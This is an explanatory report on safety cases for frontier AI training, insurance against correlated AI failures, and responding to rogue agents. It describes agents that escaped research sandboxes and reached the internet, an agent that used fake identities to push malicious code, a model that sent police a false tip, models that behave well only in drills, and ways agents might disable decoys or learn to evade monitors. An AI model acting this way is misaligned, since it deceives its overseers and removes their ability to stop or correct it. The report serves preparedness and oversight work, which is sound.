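On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as AI becomes more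 capable.

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese journalist 卜 describes how OpenAI's process would work. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a new weakness that could invalidate the safety case, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

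The dissent addresses a known problem with safety cases, that their writers may assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

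#### What a safety case can't cover

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. They don't cover the company's own use of a finished model or the model's public release, when it will have more access.

A safety case also has to describe the conditions in which a system will operate. Engineers can do this for a pump on a hospital ward, but a general-purpose model may have millions of users with different aims. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, say that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically. Jackson and colleagues say that engineers can't identify most of an AI's possible failures in advance, which is a problem for safety cases as well as risk models.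 A company would also struggle to cover in its safety case what its agents might do together with another company's.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks OpenAI's plan would be a great improvement if the company carried it out fully. But he worries that it relies on listing risks, and doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also like attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when it is prevented.

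Apollo Research, one of the four outside groups with access to OpenAI's experimental models, is examining some of the claims behind the company's safety cases. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, it will spend four months assessing whether

- training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests can provoke them to do so;
- they have attempted it during internal use;
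- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Good results on all four would be reassuring about a model's behaviour, but none would show how much harm it could do if it misbehaved. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

### What insurers will cover

thezvi would accept some damage from AI training if the amount were well within OpenAI's ability to pay and the company did pay. He thinks the situation is very different if the damage is unbounded. Insurers have a financial reason to care about the same distinction.

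Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. It should expect to pay about $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the bill will exceed $130 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the hospitals use the same model and fail together, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. An insurer that collected $130 million a year would need 77 years of premiums to cover that bill.

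Some insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that would remove almost any use of AI from several other types of policy. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not absorb 10,000 losses caused at once by one AI provider's mistake.

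These exclusions are evidence that insurers take correlated losses seriously, but they don't prove that the possible harm is unlimited. Insurers also avoid risks when they have too little data to set a price or can't predict how courts will assign blame. A policy that covers AI doesn't show that the harm is bounded either, because a $10 million policy limit caps the insurer's loss even if the accident does $10 billion of damage.

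#### Nuclear liability caps

The US government faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accident a reactor might cause. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability. Today each nuclear site carries $500 million of insurance. If damage exceeds that, the operators of all US reactors have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider what else to do if damage exceeds that total, but it has not committed a particular sum.

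Supporters of the law argue that companies would not have built reactors without the cap and that victims get a guaranteed source of compensation. Critics say the cap subsidises the industry and gives operators less reason to prevent the worst accidents. A cap for AI companies would involve the same trade-off. Without one, a company's assets and insurance would still limit what victims received.

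Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, but its law required the Fukushima Daiichi plant to have only ¥120 billion of financial cover. Compensation for the 2011 accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount, and the operator could pay it only with government support. Most of the money was for things like lost income, property and the disruption of evacuation, so the total is also a poor measure of how many people died.

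If an American reactor accident killed a thousand people, the $16 billion fund would provide $16 million for each death, before any other claims, but only $16,000 for each if it killed a million. The cap would limit what the industry has to pay, but it would not reduce the number of deaths. The measures that could do that are physical, such as a strong containment building and a site far from a large city.

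## Stopping a failure in progress and limiting the deaths

Once an AI failure has begun, the death toll depends largely on how people respond. They have to notice the failure, decide who has the authority to act, cut off the systems, restore services and care for the people affected. Delay at any step can lead to more deaths, and cutting off the systems can also kill people who depend on them.

### Ten federal practices for rogue agents

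On October 16, 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that exceed their instructions. The agencies were NIST, which develops technical standards; CISA, which helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure from cyberattacks; and the NSA, an intelligence agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the measures under each practice, including these:

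| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Give agents only the access they need; run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Securing the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs that record their actions |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Preserve the model and its records; pause similar agents too |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
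| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Warn companies whose systems the agents used, even if they were not the final target |

The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents. These measures would have made the July attack on Hugging Face harder, because OpenAI's agents coordinated through a shared service.

The practices cover only some kinds of coordinated failure. They define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight, such as operating physical machinery without permission. The earlier example of a faulty dosing assistant in a thousand hospitals probably wouldn't count, because no agent would have broken a rule. An agent that obeyed hostile instructions hidden in an email wouldn't count either, because the agencies treat its actions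 as instructed.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects to this exclusion. It also notes that the organisations rogue agents have reached were not training or testing AI, so the document isn't written for them. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap is real, since a hospital would need different instructions from an AI developer.

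### Noticing the failure

In July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation. They ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing the transfers, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. Agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to win approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

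Other organisations have taken much longer. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. These delays were in different steps (detection, notification and confirmation), but in each case an outside organisation might have needed to act much sooner.

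One way to detect an escaped agent is to plant a decoy, such as a password that no legitimate program should use, and raise an alarm if anything uses it. But an agent may recognise the decoy or disable the alarm. The federal practices therefore recommend attacking the monitors in tests, and having people and unrelated models check important findings. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

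### Who can order a stop?

When an OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions in September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If this was a highest-priority alert, they missed OpenAI's 30-minute deadline by about two hours.

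That was one run inside one company. In the example of the dosing assistant, several organisations would each control part of the system:

| Who acts | What they can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital | Its own use of the assistant | The same assistant in other hospitals |
| The company selling the assistant | That product | Other products built on the same model |
| The model's developer | The model on servers it controls | Copies that other people have downloaded |
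| A data centre's owner | Every program on its machines, including harmless ones | Copies running elsewhere |
| A government | Whatever its laws and reach allow | Systems in other countries |

Someone has to decide who acts first when an AI system fails. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and participants called for clear responsibilities across vendors, MeriTalk reports. They also warned that agent failures could develop faster than people can respond. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists coordination between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

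Governments can order a shutdown, but sometimes only by using laws written for another purpose. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. Officials feared that hackers could use Mythos to find weaknesses in other systems. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, and British customers lost access without warning. The article describes governments' legal grounds for such orders as "muddled and fragmented".

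Staff can at least practise these decisions. In-Q-Tel, an American investment organisation that works with intelligence agencies, has a 60-minute role-play in which participants deal with a fictional AI system in a dangerous situation (In-Q-Tel, 2026). A longer exercise could include the software company and the model's developer, so that staff would already have their telephone numbers in a real emergency.

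### Cutting agents off

An agent repeatedly sends requests to a model to determine its next step, so one way to stop the agent is to refuse those requests. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that does this for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Every research job has an identification number. Before a model produces output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If someone has ended the job, the software refuses the request. The refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that if Control Room fails, the system denies every request.

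This design is good because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying. But the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something decides to stop the job, and in September that decision was the slow part. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitoring model can now order the stop itself, which could remove most of the delay if the monitor recognises the danger.

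Cutting off the model doesn't stop everything the agent has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the underlying research process may keep running without new output from the model. Ordinary malware that an agent had already launched on another company's computer might also keep running. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the kill switch, or figures on how often it has used it.

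#### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations give agents no system access until the agents have passed a stand-down drill as a team. In the drill, staff order the agents to stop, then check that they are inactive and can no longer reach any systems.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill for internet providers:

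1. An authorised employee asks an agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including some that will happen later.
2. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission.
3. Staff check independently that the delayed changes did not happen, that the agent's passwords no longer work and that any tasks it passed to other agents have stopped.

The third step matters because a screen may show an order as confirmed even though it has not reached everything it was meant to stop. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system that acknowledges an order to stop while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service.

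Testing a stop order on one agent isn't enough, because a failure that is rare in one agent can be likely in a large group. If each agent had an independent 0.1% chance of leaving a task running after the order, one agent would pass almost every drill, but a group of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of leaving at least one task running. That task might restart others.

A successful drill doesn't prove that agents will stop in an emergency, because some models can recognise tests and might obey only during the drill. Drills provide stronger evidence when they test whether the surrounding systems can stop an agent that doesn't comply.

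### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

Companies have already stopped some of their most capable models:

| When | What stopped | How quickly | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, for all users | After a government order, with no warning to British customers | Models the order did not name |
| July to August | OpenAI's security tests, then one kind of training for two weeks | Staff began shutting down the tests eight days after agents reached Hugging Face | Other work, under stricter controls |
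| September | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models with tools | About two and a half hours to stop the run that caused the pause | Products that customers were already using |

The September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1, this time without internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* shows that OpenAI announced this only later in the month.

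Both companies stopped models on computers that they controlled or could cut off from users. Stopping a model that people have downloaded is much harder. Its developer can publish a warning or a corrected version, but can't make anyone act on either. Mondaq notes that a kill switch on a local device needs some form of remote access, and that the user may disable it. An agent that copied its own model to another computer would create the same problem, so under the federal practices, developers should pay particular attention to ways of copying models.

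The pauses also provide little evidence about shutting down AI that people's lives depend on. OpenAI could stop training for 11 days because no patient's care depended on the result.

### When switching off also kills

Some organisations already depend heavily on one model. *Anthropic and the Department of War* (thezvi, 2026) claimed that Maven, a US military system made by Palantir, relied exclusively on Anthropic's Claude and could not function without it. A grid operator could have the same problem if too few of its staff still knew how to balance supply and demand by hand. If payment systems stopped, people without cash might be unable to buy food or medicine.

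Even a brief interruption can be dangerous. The US Department of Defense describes a case in which a software upgrade rebooted a computer and interfered with an alarm, leaving a fire undetected for three and a half hours.

#### One hospital, with and without paper charts

Suppose a fault in a hospital's prescribing software kills one patient a day, and the repair will take four days. The hospital has let its staff forget how to work without the software. If managers switch it off, nurses can't see allergies or current medicines, treatment slows, and three patients die each day. A second hospital has the same fault, but it prints a medication chart for every patient each morning, and its staff practise using them. If it switches the software off, one patient dies every five days. The figures are invented.

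| Choice | Deaths over four days | Deaths in 1,000 such hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the faulty software running | 4 | 4,000 |
| Switch it off without a manual fallback | 12 | 12,000 |
| Switch it off with a practised manual fallback | 0.8 | 800 |

The managers of the first hospital would save lives by leaving the dangerous software on. Paper charts change the right decision, because with them, switching the software off prevents most of the deaths.

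The charts also let managers act before they are certain. If a fault in the software would kill one patient a day, and switching the software off would kill 0.2, the second hospital should switch it off whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%. With more practice, the hospital might reduce the deaths from switching off to 0.05 a day, which would lower the threshold to 5%. An alarm from the warning program in the earlier example would then justify a shutdown, even though only 8% of its alarms were correct. The first hospital shouldn't switch off the software even if it is certain of the fault, because the shutdown would kill more patients than the fault.

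Going back to the previous version of the software might be better than either choice, if the hospital kept a copy and the old version doesn't have the same fault. Managers might also turn off only the dosing advice and keep the patient records running. Both options require them to know which part is faulty. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may suspend far more systems than necessary when they can't tell how far an AI incident has spread.

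Control Room denies every request when it fails. This rule suits research better than hospitals, because a research job can wait, whereas a ventilator needs a safe basic setting that it can maintain without the AI.

### Restoring services

Engineers who restart a system too early may set off the failure again. The federal practices call for rebuilding from versions known to be good, checking that monitors and shutdown controls work, and replaying the incident against the new defences. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should approve the remaining risk before work resumes.

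If the incident happened during training, the repair can make the model more dangerous. For example, if developers penalise a model each time a monitor catches it breaking a rule, it may learn to evade the monitor rather than follow the rule. Under the practices, developers should therefore recover in a way that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

The order of recovery work differs between systems such as hospitals and power grids. In a grid, a few power stations have to start without outside electricity before engineers can use them to restart others, and repair crews need working telephones to coordinate. Engineers have more experience recovering from ordinary cyberattacks than from AI failures. A draft guide by NIST (2026), for example, covers restoring factory control systems after an attack. Backups help after either kind of incident, but engineers need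 to know when the trouble began so they can choose a clean one. If an agent had been inside a network for 72 days, a backup from the previous week might contain whatever it left behind.

### Caring for the people affected

Officials need to start helping people before they fully understand the failure. After a blackout, they need to find those who rely on electric medical equipment, keep nursing homes at a safe temperature and get dialysis patients to a working clinic. The US health department already counts the Medicare patients in each area who use such equipment. Those records will help only if local officials can still read them when their computers are down, which may mean keeping printed lists.

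Care also has to continue after power returns, because most of Spain's excess deaths occurred then. Local officials could keep visiting frail people for several days, even if the official death toll looks low.

Neighbouring regions usually provide much of the help in a disaster, but a coordinated failure may affect them at the same time. If ten towns each plan to borrow the same mobile generator, only one can use it at a time. A realistic exercise would have everyone ask for help on the same day.

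### Planning by governments

Somani, Friedman and colleagues examined these problems for RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a year before the Hugging Face attack. They found no agreed warning signs of a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommended shared definitions, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and closer coordination between companies and governments. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI gained significant control over resources before anyone detected it.

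The October 2026 practices include a definition and call for drills, but leave a common severity scale for future work. A company and a government could therefore agree that an incident had happened but disagree about whether it was an emergency.

A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that companies won't prepare adequately for such events because they don't bear the losses that fall on society as a whole. He proposes "algorithmic preparedness", with five principles for regulators: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and recalibrating risk. These are principles for writing regulations, so a health ministry would still need an emergency plan.

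In May 2026, the Australian cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC, and five counterparts from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand gave more direct advice to organisations that use agents. TinyFish quotes them as saying that organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A hospital could follow this advice by keeping its paper charts.

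#### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It might be most useful for preventing an accident from becoming a war. If agents from an American company caused a blackout in a Chinese city, Chinese officials might suspect an attack. American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened and share what they knew about stopping the agents.

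A crisis channel between governments is useful only if officials know whether their own country's AI systems are involved. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the theft of data from Hugging Face. An American official who received a call from Beijing during that time could have honestly denied any American involvement and been wrong. A useful channel therefore needs fast reporting from companies, staff who can answer at any hour, and enough trust for each side to believe the other.

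### Strengthening hospitals, grids and disease surveillance

A generator works the same way whether a storm, a criminal or a faulty AI has cut the power. This is the best argument for strengthening essential services, since it doesn't depend on a forecast of AI catastrophe.

Suppose ordinary causes black out a city once every 20 years, with 90 excess deaths each time, as in New York in 2003. If generators and home visits halved the toll, they would save an average of 2.25 lives a year. If AI failures added one more such blackout a century, they would save 2.7. Five-sixths of the benefit would therefore remain even if AI posed no risk.

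Florida adopted one such measure after residents died in an overheated nursing home following Hurricane Irma. The state required nursing homes to have backup power and enough fuel to keep residents at a safe temperature for four days. That is many times longer than Spain's blackout, but parts of Puerto Rico went without power for months.

Disease surveillance has a similar advantage, because laboratories can look for a new virus without knowing where it came from. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found nine days earlier is an eighth of the size. Early detection saves lives only if officials act and hospitals have the staff and supplies to respond.

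These defences work less well against an attacker that can adapt. Unlike a storm, an attacker might target the one hospital without a generator. It could also interfere with fuel deliveries, corrupt the data that health officials rely on, or wait for a heatwave. Starting a hundred outbreaks at once instead of one would give it the equivalent of about 20 days of growth, more than twice what the earlier warning saved.

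Simple backups are harder to defeat this way. An attacker can't change a printed chart over the internet, and a generator with manual controls doesn't share a software fault with the grid. Someone could still burn the charts or steal the fuel, but doing so in a thousand hospitals would take people or robots at each one. An AI that controlled that many people or robots, or an army, could overcome most of these defences.
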